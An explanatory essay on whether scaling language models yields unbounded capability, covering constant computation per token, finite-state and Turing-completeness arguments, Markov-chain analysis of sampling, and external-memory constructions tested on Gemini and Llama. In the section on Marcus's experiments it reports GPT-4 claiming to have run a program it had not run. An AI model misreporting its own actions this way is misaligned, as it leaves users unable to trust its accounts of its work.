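# Can scaling a language model's size and context yield unbounded capability?

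## What does each side claim?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Almost all the well-known ones are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Much of their progress has come from scaling, which means giving them more parameters (internal numbers), more layers of processing, and more text to work with at once. One side claims that scaling can meet any computational demand, because for every task some model is large enough. The other side replies that every model anyone has built is a finite device, and infers that its capability has a bound. Both arguments rely on a few technical terms, and much of the disagreement comes from using them loosely.

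### Terms, with a small example

Suppose someone types "101×101=" into a language model. *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of 2024 lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, uses the same multiplication as its example. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. If each character here is one token, the prompt has eight. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, whose length is called the embedding dimension, or width. It then applies its layers one after another, and each layer revises every token's list using the tokens before it. The number of layers is called the depth, and the number of bits used to store each number is called the precision. In a toy model with width 4 and 16-bit precision, the prompt takes up 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 bits at each layer.

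A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule, commonly to take the most likely token, then selects one, which is added to the end of the text before the next pass begins. Writing "10201" with one token per digit therefore takes five forward passes.

Models often do better on such questions when they write out some working first. This one might produce "101×100=10100," and then "10100+101=" before it gives the answer. Those 24 intermediate tokens are called a chain of thought. The model uses them as input for later tokens, and each requires another forward pass, so the answer takes 29 passes through the same layers. The prompt, working and answer come to 37 tokens, and a model can process only as many tokens at once as fit in its context window. If the window held 32, the start of the question would be outside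 it by the time the model wrote the last digit, unless separate software, called a context manager, chose which tokens to keep.

The remaining terms come from the theory of computation. A finite-state machine has a fixed, finite number of internal states and no other memory. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example of a wheel that turns by a third of a revolution every second unless a lever stops it, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A table of six entries, one for each combination of wheel position and lever position, determines every move the wheel makes. A Turing machine also has a finite-state control, but this control reads and writes symbols on a tape that never runs out, as Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* explains. Turing machines are the standard definition of what a step-by-step procedure can compute. If no Turing machine can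 compute a function, no computer that could be built can compute it either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. For both sides of this debate, "unbounded" capability therefore means at most the ability to compute whatever a Turing machine can.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Cui, Wei and He (2026) call a class of devices Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, the class contains a device that computes the same function. Each of these devices must accept inputs of any length, because the Turing machine it matches does. The definition sets no limit on the time or computing resources a device uses.

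### The argument over constant work per token

In 2023 Jonathan Marcus, who had built AI systems for high-frequency trading but had never worked with generative models, posted *LLMs and computation complexity* on the discussion forum LessWrong. He started from the fact that a given model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the token is to predict. He then compared two blanks a model might have to fill in. The first was the last word of "The richest country in North America is the United States of". The second was the result of applying SHA1, a function that scrambles a text into a code of fixed length, 500 times in a row to the string "abc123". The second blank requires a great deal of calculation, while the first requires almost none and only a little knowledge, yet the model does the same amount of computation for both. Marcus concluded that no language model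 can fill in the second blank, arguing that if one could, every problem would be solvable in constant time, which is provably false.

He put the ceiling at roughly O(n²), a notation for work that grows no faster than the square of n. Processing each new token involves all the earlier ones, so n tokens take about n × n steps. He then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on tasks below and above that ceiling. It sorted 100 random integers correctly. It also multiplied a 3×3 matrix by itself, which takes n³ multiplications by the textbook method, when it wrote out the steps. Without them, it gave a matrix of the right shape with entries of about the right length, but every entry was wrong. When he asked it for four numbers from a list that add up to a target, again without letting it write out steps, it returned three from the list and invented the fourth.

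The tests carry less weight than Marcus first gave them. Multiplying two 3×3 matrices always takes 27 multiplications, so the n³ growth rate is irrelevant, and GPT-4's failure is evidence only about GPT-4. When Marcus let GPT-4 show its working on the four-number task, it wrote a program, printed a statement that it had run the program, and gave four numbers with the right total. Marcus later ran the code and got a different set of four, so GPT-4 had produced a valid answer without running it. Luck is a plausible explanation, because fifty numbers between 1 and 100 form about 230,000 groups of four with fewer than 400 possible totals, so a typical target has hundreds of solutions.

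The main challenge came from a commenter named bayesed, who asked whether Marcus really thought it impossible to build a model that multiplies 3×3 matrices in one go. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes c·n³ operations, and a model does s operations per token, where s depends on the model's size. A small model can multiply the matrices by writing about n³ tokens of working, since s·n³ can exceed c·n³. A larger model can skip the working if its s is big enough for s·n to exceed c·n³. (An n×n answer has n² entries, so n² tokens would be a fairer count than n, and s would then have to grow in proportion to n.) The same reasoning applies to the SHA1 example. Five hundred rounds on a short string are a fixed amount of work, and one can imagine a network with enough layers to do them all in a single pass. Such a model would have solved one problem up to a fixed size, rather than every problem in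 constant time.

This is the plainest form of the scaling argument, that any given model has a limit per token, but one can always build a bigger model and so raise the limit as high as one likes. In the same comment, bayesed "cautiously" agreed that for any model of the GPT type there is some n at which it can no longer multiply n×n matrices without writing out intermediate steps. Marcus accepted that he had not found a fundamental upper bound, and compared this to how he multiplies numbers up to 20 in his head but writes larger ones down. He still could not see how training would ever arrive at the right circuit for a hash function such as SHA1, even in a network with room for it, because training works by small improvements and an almost correct SHA1 gives entirely wrong output. His doubt was about whether the task is learnable, meaning that training finds weights that do it, and not whether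 it is expressible, meaning that such weights exist.

Another commenter doubted that bigger constants would help, because the constant a model needs still grows as fast as the problem does, and GPT's is not big enough. The commenter argued that bayesed's objection could be raised against any statement about growth rates, and that large instances would still take a lot of computation. A different commenter proposed setting aside constant time and asking how small a network can be and still solve problems of a given class at size N. Even if the bounds were too loose to give that figure, the commenter added, they could still support the weaker impossibility result that no economically feasible model can handle the class from a certain size upward.

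Two other commenters tested how much the "constant work" argument can prove. One pointed out that a person with a finite time to think also performs a constant amount of computation, yet nobody infers that people cannot solve hard problems. The other imagined passing the last layer's output from one copy of GPT-4, before it becomes a token, to a second copy and then a third. From the outside, the chain would just be a deeper model. Someone objected that a copy trained to receive tokens has not been trained on such inputs, but this objection is again about training and doesn't address the claim about expressibility.

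The exchange was less settled on chain of thought, the other way to get more computation. One commenter asked why Marcus had called it a neat trick rather than an important improvement, given that it entirely removes the restriction to constant-time problems. Marcus replied that he had conflicting instincts. He had watched the model use tens of trillions of operations to compute a 3×3 product, which seemed to him "like building a humanoid robot and teaching it to use an abacus". But he added that people solve very hard problems by writing, which is also inefficient. Chain of thought works only if the intermediate steps fit in the context window.

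Marcus thought the limit on work per token made near-term catastrophe from AI less likely. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same premise. One invocation of GPT-3 runs in constant time, so however it is trained, some division problems will be too long for it to do in one step. Yet the essay gives a median date of about 2030 for artificial general intelligence. It argues that if a model that provably cannot divide large integers internally can write working code and keep a story consistent, then much of what people call intelligence may need less computation per step than anyone had assumed. I see no way to choose between the two forecasts from the shared premise.

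### The order of the quantifiers

The finite-state objection is that a model with a fixed number of weights, a fixed context window and fixed precision can be in only finitely many configurations, so it is a finite-state machine. Such a model, however large, therefore cannot perform some tasks that a Turing machine can perform on inputs of every length.

Set this beside bayesed's argument and the two turn out to be compatible:

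- For every problem size n, there is a model that solves the problem at size n.
- There is a model that solves the problem at every size n.

The scaling argument supports the upper statement, and the finite-state objection counts against the lower one. The statements differ only in the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", but that order changes the meaning. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. In ordinary English, "There is a model for every problem size" can carry either meaning, so people who interpret it differently will disagree without contradicting each other.

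The upper statement is also easier to satisfy than it looks. At any given size, a problem has finitely many possible inputs, so a finite table of correct answers exists, and a large enough network could store it. This holds even for problems that no Turing machine solves, where nobody has a general procedure for filling in the table. The claim that a sufficient model exists for each size is therefore true, but it has little content without an account of how large the model must be and how to find its weights.

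Cui and colleagues distinguish a fixed system from a scaling family. A fixed system is one transformer with constant weights, window and precision, together with one decoding rule and one context manager, applied to inputs of every length. A scaling family is a series of models in which the window, the precision or the depth grows with the input. Cui and colleagues draw a comparison with Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that each accept inputs of a single length. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a machine decides a question in time T(n), then for each n a circuit of size on the order of T(n)² decides it for inputs of length n. This result bounds the size of a separate circuit for each length and does not show that any one circuit is universal. Cui and colleagues read most proofs that "transformers are Turing-complete" in the same way.

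The theorem in the Notre Dame notes is a good test of that reading because it appears to concern a single model. It states that for any Turing machine, there is a transformer that simulates the machine on every input, given enough intermediate steps. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log in which each token records the machine's new state, the symbol just written and the direction of the head's move. To read the cell under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks back for the latest entry written there. The weights never change, but the whole log has to stay in the context window, which must hold about n + t tokens after t steps on an input of length n. The construction also labels position i with numbers such as i² and 1/(i + 1), which need more bits as i grows. Whether this is one model or a family depends on whether the window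 and the precision count as part of the model.

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, a critic of these theorems, changed his mind on this point. In the original version of his blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), he wrote that it was easy to prove they are not, arguing that a finite-state machine can simulate any transformer. He later withdrew the claim as false. He had assumed that the maximum window was built into the model, but the attention mechanism can in principle process a sequence of any length, even if the results get worse beyond some point. He treats precision similarly, and compares raising it to moving a program to a computer with more memory. In October 2024 he still held that nobody had shown the standard transformer to be Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues, whose paper grew out of his post, treat the window as part of the model because every deployed model has one.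 Their convention is better for claims about products people use, but Akhlaghpour's correction still holds for claims about the architecture.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) narrows the gap between the two sides. Unlike the earlier proofs, it keeps the model's size in bits constant. The context window still has to grow with the amount of memory the task needs, so Cui and colleagues count the result among the scaling families.

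People had this argument about ordinary computers long before language models existed. Turing conceded in 1950 that most actual digital computers have only a finite store, but he saw no theoretical difficulty in an unlimited one. Only a finite amount can ever have been built, he wrote, "but we can imagine more and more being added as required". He called such machines "infinitive capacity computers". This is an early form of the scaling argument, but Turing also understood the finite-state side, and a few paragraphs later he put the number of states of the computer then running at Manchester at about 2 to the power of 165,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* similarly says that modern computers can compute whatever an algorithm can for as long as they have time and memory, while a universal machine in the strict sense has unbounded memory. In the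 forum thread *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* one participant argues that running out of memory is unimportant because the same code will run on a bigger computer, and another answers that every computer that can physically be built is still bounded.

Turing's picture only partly fits language models. Adding memory to a computer gives the same program more room. A longer context window or higher precision can work like that, at least in principle. Extra width or depth cannot, because the added layers and dimensions need weights that someone has to train. Until then, a bigger model has no equivalent of the "same code" that the forum participant moves to a bigger machine.

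### Three readings of "unbounded capability"

"Unbounded capability" can mean that one fixed system handles a task at every size, as Turing-completeness requires. The objection that a language model is a finite-state machine applies directly to this reading, and it is correct for a model with nothing outside its context window. It may not hold for a model with a context manager that stores text elsewhere and brings it back when needed.

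Unbounded capability can also mean that for any task of a given size, some possible model is large enough to do it. This is bayesed's position, and it was also Turing's when he turned to his own test. He asked whether one particular computer, given "adequate storage", more speed and a suitable program, could pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that adequate storage for five minutes of questioning would be about 10⁹ binary digits, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine. A system with finitely many states can be sufficient in this sense because it has to meet only a finite demand.

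It can also mean a sufficient system that someone can build and afford. Taken literally, for every task and every size, this is false, because some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Turing machines notes. The more useful question is how large a task a given budget can handle, and the reply about constants in the 2023 thread is a fair point here. A budget can cover very large tasks if the resources needed grow slowly with task size, but any budget soon runs out if they double with every added element.

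The size of the task is clear for matrices and hash functions. Marcus said he cared less about those than about whether a model could carry out a fifty-step plan for world domination, make important discoveries in nanotechnology or earn billions in financial markets. He did not know how to work out the computational complexity of these tasks, and nobody in the thread gave a figure.

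## Does being finite-state set a limit that matters?

The strongest form of the finite-state objection is a short proof that, under certain assumptions, a language model must either halt or repeat itself forever. The proof assumes a model with fixed weights, a vocabulary of V tokens and a window that holds N of them. The model always outputs the most probable token, and once the window is full, it drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. Each full window therefore determines the next. A full window can have V^N different contents, so if the model never halts, some contents must recur within V^N tokens of the window filling up. The model then outputs the same tokens as it did the first time, and so repeats the same passage forever.

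A simple example is a machine with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. It writes 0 if the digits in the window add up to an even number, and 1 otherwise. Starting from 001, it writes 1, 0, 0, 1, which returns the window to 001, so the sequence repeats. From 000 it writes only zeros, from 111 it writes only ones, and from 010 it alternates between 1 and 0. Each of the eight possible windows lies on one of these four loops, and the starting text determines which loop the machine follows.

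Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, states the general result that any deterministic language model reading strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, another name for a finite-state machine. Chatbots, however, are usually not deterministic, because they draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities. Different windows can then follow the same window, so the output need not loop, although the number of possible windows is still finite.

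### What follows when the model draws at random

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as one. Each state is the whole content of the context window, because the probabilities for the next token depend on more than the last one. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of N tokens, there are V + V² + … + V^N = V(V^N − 1)/(V − 1) states, including windows that are not yet full. For GPT-3, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, this comes to about 10^9628 (Zekri, 2025, slides for a talk on the paper). The full table of transition probabilities is too large to store, but a single forward pass computes any row of it.

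The paper's main result about long texts is that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, meaning that each window's long-run frequency is the same for every prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the conditions for such a result in n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. Every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. Random sampling meets both conditions if every token always has some chance of coming next. A model that always picks the most likely token generally does not, and the three-digit machine has four loops with no path between them.

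If every token has a nonzero probability, a chain at its stationary distribution keeps visiting every possible full window, including those that break off a repetition. Zekri and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that a model which reaches this distribution should fall into a deterministic loop. They link this loop to the repetitive text that real models often produce.

Their bound on the speed of convergence also rules out this explanation. After n tokens, the probability of each window differs from its long-run value by at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/N⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in N tokens. From any window, the probabilities of reaching the V^N possible windows add up to 1, so ε cannot exceed 1/V^N. For GPT-3 that is about 10^−9628, which makes the bound almost uninformative until the model has written some 10^9631 tokens. (A chart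 in the paper sets ε at 10^−6 for three real language models, far above the maximum possible for any of them.) A model that repeats itself after a few hundred tokens does so because of the probabilities it has learned, long before it could run out of states.

The paper's toy experiment shows how the prompt loses its influence. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on 40 digits that followed the three-digit rule above, then prompted it with every possible string to fill in its table of 14 states. They varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 2 the chain settled into its long-run frequencies within 30 steps, and at temperature 1 it took 300 steps. At 0.2, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, the chain had not settled after a million steps.

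The number of states is also a poor guide to how much training text a model needs. GPT-3 trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, while its transition table has about 10^9632 non-zero entries. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), in its first version, derives an amount of training text that is sufficient and grows in proportion to the vocabulary. Estimating the transitions by counting how often each occurs would require an amount that grows like V^N. The derivation assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, and it bounds the average error on text of the same kind, so a model could still be badly wrong on windows that rarely occur. In a related test, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, received sequences from a 700-state chain in its prompt and estimated the transition probabilities better than counting did. With a three-state chain, there was no clear difference.

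### Five million digits and two megabytes

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000,000 tokens, which is typical of large current models. The window can be filled in 100,000^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, different ways. For comparison, the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms.

The same million-token window is a small amount of memory. Specifying one of 100,000 possible tokens takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a million tokens take about 16.6 million bits. That is about 2 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo.

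Both figures are correct because a device with n bits of memory has 2^n states, and 2^16,600,000 is about 10^5,000,000. Any device with even a modest memory has an enormous number of states. The Manchester computer that Turing described had 2^165,000 states but only about 20 kilobytes of storage, a hundredth of this window.

The number of states determines when the loop in the proof must begin. A model writing 1,000 tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^21 by now, so the guarantee of a loop has no practical consequences. For instance, a model that counts upwards from 1 only needs room for the last number and the next one, so it could in principle continue until the numbers were nearly half a million digits long.

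The 2-megabyte figure is more informative because it limits what the model can carry from one part of a job to the next. A task that requires holding 3 megabytes of unpredictable data at once will not fit in the window, whatever the weights are. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* shows that, for the kind of transformer it studies, a model with a given window length can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a corresponding amount of tape.

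Two megabytes of working memory is still enough for a lot of computing. It is about 30 times what the 6502, the processor in the Apple II, can address. The model's program and general knowledge don't take up any of this space, since they are stored in the weights. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters occupy 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

The numbers a model computes inside its layers also take up far more than 2 megabytes. If the model recomputes them from the window at every step, they add no information about the past to what is already in the text. Some software instead keeps the values it computed earlier, which can contain information about tokens that have left the window. The memory is then larger, but at fixed precision it is still finite, so the proof still holds with a larger number of possible states.

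### A task that outgrows every finite machine

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, like "abba". Suppose a machine with S states reads a string of a's and b's once, from left to right, and then answers whether it was a palindrome. There are 2^m possible first halves of length m. When 2^m is larger than S, at least two different first halves, u and w, must leave the machine in the same state. If the second half is u written backwards, the whole string is a palindrome when the first half was u but not when it was w. The machine gives the same answer in both cases, because it was in the same state when the second half began, so one of the answers is wrong. Adding states can increase the length of string the machine handles correctly, but it will still fail on some strings once 2^m exceeds the new number of states.

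By this argument, the model with 10^5,000,000 possible windows must make an error on at least one string of about 33 million letters. This holds even if software condenses the text as it comes in, as long as nothing is stored outside the million tokens. A model that just drops its oldest token to make room fails on much shorter strings. At one letter per token, it drops the first letter of a 1,000,001-letter string just as the last one arrives, so it cannot check whether the two match.

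The theorem does not rule out success on strings shorter than the bound. A string of 600,000 letters leaves room for 400,000 tokens of working. At one token per comparison, the model needs only 300,000 of them to compare the first letter with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on to the middle. With suitable weights and enough precision, one model could do this for every string up to that length. There are 2^600,000 strings of the full length alone, far too many for a table of answers, but the model needs only one procedure. Whether training would find that procedure is a separate question.

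### Laptops and brains

A common reply is that the objection would also count against ordinary computers. In the forum thread *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, a commenter called β-redex applied it to them. A computer with a total of n bits in its memory, storage and processor has 2^n states, so it must halt or loop within 2^n steps. In principle, one could therefore determine whether any program on it ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for Turing machines in general.

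The blog post *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025) accepts that a model with a finite window is only an n-gram model, but argues that by the same logic humans are finite-state machines, because the molecules in a brain can be arranged in only finitely many ways. This argument refutes the claim that a finite-state machine cannot do the work of a programmer or a mathematician, but it gives no reason to think that a particular language model can.

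Defenders of the objection can answer that engineers have a good reason to treat laptops as Turing machines anyway, since one can add memory. Akhlaghpour's essay, which the thread discusses, turns this into a test, by which a system is Turing-equivalent if its "descriptor" (its program or specification) sets no limit on memory, even if physics does. He gives the example of a single program that counts correctly as far as the available memory allows, whereas a finite-state machine that counts to some large number needs a new description to count any further.

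Another commenter, jbash, replied that real hardware fails this test too. A program for the 6502 processor cannot use more than 64 kilobytes, and no processor ever built can address unlimited storage. He also argued that a useful definition of "can" has to account for efficiency, as cryptographers do when they assume that an adversary can perform only a limited number of operations. β-redex found it more interesting to ask why Turing machines model real computers so well despite existing only in theory. He answered that most real problems fit comfortably in finite memory, and the cases where memory runs out are easy to predict.

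Akhlaghpour's test is the right one for comparing language models with laptops, because it checks whether more hardware alone would let the same system do more. But jbash's example shows that passing is a matter of degree. Adding memory lets a laptop do more only up to the largest address its processor can handle, a limit so high that programmers seldom think about it. The question for a language model is therefore whether its context window can grow while its weights stay the same.

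### Is the window limit part of the model?

Akhlaghpour's withdrawn proof assumed that a transformer's width limits the number of tokens it can process. In the correction to *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* he explained that it does not. He had been misled by the habit of calling transformers feed-forward networks, which suggests a fixed number of neurons and connections. An attention layer compares each token with all the earlier ones and combines information from them in a weighted average. It uses the same weight matrices for every comparison, so a longer text requires more comparisons but no new weights. The growing text can also store information, and he concluded that this leaves open whether transformers are Turing-complete. He revised his criticisms of sixteen papers on the subject, but still held that five wrongly claim Turing-completeness for their models and that eight prove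 it for models that differ from transformers in critical ways.

He is right about attention. But a transformer also needs a positional encoding to represent the order of its tokens, and whether the window can grow depends on which encoding it uses.

- **A learned table.** GPT-3 has a separately trained vector for each of its 2,048 positions and nothing for position 2,049. The limit is in the weights, so the original finite-state proof is correct for this model.
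- **A fixed formula.** The 2017 transformer computes each position's vector from sines and cosines, which give a value for any position.
- **Rotation.** Meta's Llama models rotate the vectors they compare by an angle that depends on position, so that the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. Every distance has an angle.
- **A distance penalty.** Some models lower a token's attention score in proportion to how far back it is. The rule covers every distance, but at fixed precision the attention paid to very distant tokens rounds to zero, which brings back a finite reach.

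If a model encodes token positions with a formula or rotation, its context window can grow without new weights, much as a laptop can take more memory, but the results may get worse.

Whether a transformer is Turing-complete also depends on its numerical precision. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, prove their theorem for transformers with arbitrary internal precision and show that it fails at fixed precision. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* concludes that fixed precision is enough if the window is long enough. Both can be right only because they define the model differently, so "a transformer with an unlimited window" is too loose a description to determine whether the model is Turing-complete. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024) open their lecture slides, *Transformers and Turing Machines*, with the claim that transformers are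 Turing-complete, then label it "too informal" and replace it with a version that specifies position embeddings, intermediate steps and a particular kind of attention.

The limit set by fixed precision is also very high. Even a position label of four 16-bit numbers can take 2^64 values, about 18 billion billion.

*Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* argues that even an infinite window would not make GPT models Turing-complete. The numbers inside the model stay within fixed bounds, so the token that ends the text always has at least some minimum probability, and the model is certain to stop eventually. This argument applies to models that pick tokens at random, but not to models that always pick the most likely token, because those stop only when the end token ranks first.

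Every deployed model still has a maximum context window, so the finite-state limit applies to any of these models that has no memory outside that window.

But V^N, the number the objection relies on, depends only on the vocabulary and the window. It is the same for a model with ten layers as for one with a thousand, and the same for a trained model as for one with random weights. The proof applies equally to a model that writes working software and one that writes only gibberish, so it can't be used to determine where useful ability stops.

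## What can one fixed model compute with memory outside its window?

The finite-state proof assumes that text is lost once it leaves the window. Software around the model can store that text and put parts of it back later. The same window can then occur twice with different text in storage, so the output no longer has to loop. The model keeps the same weights, window size and precision. Real storage is finite too, but anyone can add more without retraining the model. Such a system therefore passes Akhlaghpour's test about as well as a laptop does.

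Cui and colleagues describe the whole system as a triple (T, D, C). T is the transformer, with a window of N tokens, D is the decoding rule, and C is the context manager, which holds a string of any length, initially the whole input. At each step, C selects which tokens go into the window, T and D produce a new token, and C uses that token to update its string.

This definition puts no limit on C, which can make the question trivial. If C can run Python programs, Cui and colleagues point out, the system is Turing-complete "regardless of T". T could output the same token every time, because C could do all the computing. For their own proofs they therefore allow C only a fixed amount of working memory besides the stored text, and only simple operations, such as taking a token from one end of the text or adding one at the other. Combining these proofs with results from earlier papers, they find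 that the system's power depends on how C stores text:

| What the software does with the text | Memory for an input of n tokens | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | Constant | At most what a finite-state machine can |
| Keeps a queue, adding one token for each one it removes | Proportional to n | Exactly what a Turing machine with that much tape can |
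| Keeps a queue that can grow | Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write a separate memory | Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can |

### Summaries

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a command that replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. In Cui and colleagues' version, the model reads the input from the start until its window is almost full. The software then inserts a token that prompts the model to write a summary. This summary replaces everything the model has read so far, and the model continues reading from where it stopped.

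The proof uses a Turing machine to simulate this system, reading the input once from left to right. The machine stores the current window in N cells and uses a fixed number of others to compute each forward pass. When the window fills up, the machine overwrites it with the summary. The number of cells doesn't depend on the input length, and a Turing machine with constant working space can recognise only what a finite-state machine can.

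The palindrome argument therefore applies again. On long enough inputs, such a system also fails to check whether the second half of a text repeats the first, or whether a sum in binary is correct. Better summaries would not help, because the proof holds whatever they contain.

A larger window gives the system more states. Cui and colleagues suggest that this growth offers another perspective on scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models with size. That seems doubtful, since an untrained model with the same window has just as many states.

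The theorem covers only systems that keep nothing but the summary. It doesn't cover a coding assistant that can reopen the original files, because those files serve as additional memory.

### A queue of four letters

Suppose the software keeps the whole text in a queue instead. At each step, the model receives the N tokens at the front and outputs one token. The software adds that token at the back and deletes the one at the front. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed that this queue can imitate the tape of a Turing machine, even with a window of two symbols. This is an unusual way to use a language model, because the model learned to predict the token just after its window, but here its output goes to the back of the queue.

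The difficulty is that a Turing machine's head moves both left and right, while a queue moves in only one direction. For example, a tape might have four cells, a b c d, with a capital letter marking the head. When the head is on the third cell, the queue contains a b C d. The model follows one rule: it outputs the first letter it receives, as a capital if the second letter is a capital and in lower case otherwise.

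| Step | Model receives | Model outputs | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b | a | b C d a |
| 2 | b C | B | C d a B |
| 3 | C d | c | d a B c |
| 4 | d a | d | a B c d |

After four steps the letters are back in their original order, and the head has moved one cell to the left.

Moving the head right is harder because when the model receives "C d", it can mark only its copy of c. By the time it outputs a copy of d, the capital C has left the front of the queue. If the same rule keeps running, the capital continues leftwards around the loop, and after nine steps the queue reads b c D a. The head is now one cell to the right of where it started, but a two-letter window doesn't contain enough information for the model to stop there. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with additional marks. One stays at the starting cell, while a fast one and a slow one travel around the queue.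 When the slow mark reaches the cell to the right of the start, the model sends a final signal around the queue to fix the head there.

Simulating a Turing machine this way is very slow. On a tape of n cells, a step that moves the head left takes 2n calls to the model, and a step that moves it right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls. For 1,000 cells, that is 2,000 calls for a left move and about a billion for a right move. At 1,000 calls a second, one right move would take about eleven and a half days.

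In the full construction, the symbol under the head also records the Turing machine's state. A rule that applies there can therefore write a new tape symbol and change the state, as the machine would.

The queue in this example never changes length, because each step adds one symbol and deletes one. Cui and colleagues use this to prove that the system needs no more than linear space. A Turing machine can copy the n tokens onto its tape and compute each forward pass with a fixed number of extra cells. With V possible tokens there are V^n possible queues, so a deterministic system must still halt or loop, but the limit on how many steps it can take first now rises with the length of the input.

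To show that the system can use all of this space, Cui and colleagues also build a single-layer transformer that can follow any table of rules for pairs of symbols. Two attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights, identify the two symbols. The transformer has one internal value for each possible pair, and the value for the identified pair switches on and selects the output that the table prescribes. This makes the transformer a look-up table, with width K² + 3K for K symbols.

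Unlimited memory requires a queue that can grow. When the head reaches the end of the tape, the model outputs two symbols, a blank cell and a new end mark, but the software still deletes only one. This change gives the system the full power of a Turing machine. The model can keep producing one token per call if the software calls it twice, with a control token that specifies which of the two symbols to output.

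### All the answers are in the prompt

Schuurmans and colleagues then tested whether an existing model could run such a queue without further training. They started from a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine described on its tape. Theirs has only 15 states and two tape symbols. Their translation of it into queue form has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of those rules output two symbols.

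Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that contained the complete set of rules. With random sampling turned off, the model gave the correct output for each of the 2,027 pairs. The model receives only the prompt and two symbols at each step, so these pairs cover every case that can come up. This finite test therefore proves that the system would run any program correctly, as long as the model's replies stay the same and there is room for the queue. They conclude that Gemini with this form of decoding is "a general purpose computer".

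Schuurmans had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 using Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and a dictionary that stored values under names. The dictionary held the tape, the position of the head and the next prompt. Each state of the same universal machine had its own prompt, and software inserted the symbol under the head into it. The model replied with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt, and simple pattern-matching software carried out these instructions. The model passed all 29 tests needed to cover every combination of state and symbol. This design needs one model call per step, whichever direction the head moves, while the queue design can need a billion calls for a single step.

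It was also fragile. Schuurmans reported that some other models failed, the prompts were hard to get right, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". Cui and colleagues add that the 2023 paper tests a real model's individual steps but gives no construction showing how a transformer performs them.

The 2024 paper criticises the 2023 paper for leaving some of the computation to the pattern-matching software. The criticism could go further, because almost every one of the 2023 prompts already contains the correct reply for each of the two symbols, and the model only has to choose between them. The software can also look up a value whose name it has just looked up. The system would therefore still be universal if one stored the replies under names such as A0 and A1, let the software fetch the right one, and replaced the language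 model with a program that repeats its input.

This problem remains when a queue replaces the dictionary. Gemini's prompt also contains every answer, so a table with 2,027 entries could take the model's place. Schuurmans and colleagues prove something similar: with the same decoding, any Turing machine can run on a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from only the three before it. Their test does show that Gemini 1.5 Pro could follow a long list of arbitrary rules without a mistake, which is useful but far from the ability to solve any solvable problem.

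### Networks with random weights

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, extend the result to untrained networks. They use a smaller version of the queue system, with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. They first checked it on a later release of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google retired that model, so outsiders could no longer verify the result. They then repeated the check successfully on Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published, using a prompt found by automated search.

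For the main experiment, they created networks with random weights and did not train them. A random network cannot follow a written prompt, so they trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, to translate for it. The encoder turns each of the 249 symbols into a code, which is a list of numbers, and the decoder turns codes back into symbols. Training adjusted these codes until the frozen network, given the codes for any two symbols, produced the output the rules require. They tried 30 random starts for each of three designs: an attention network, a recurrent network (an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time) and a less common type that updates some of its own weights as it reads. With 64 numbers per code, every run succeeded within 20,000 rounds of training, and some needed only about 1,000. The method failed below a minimum size, which differed between designs.

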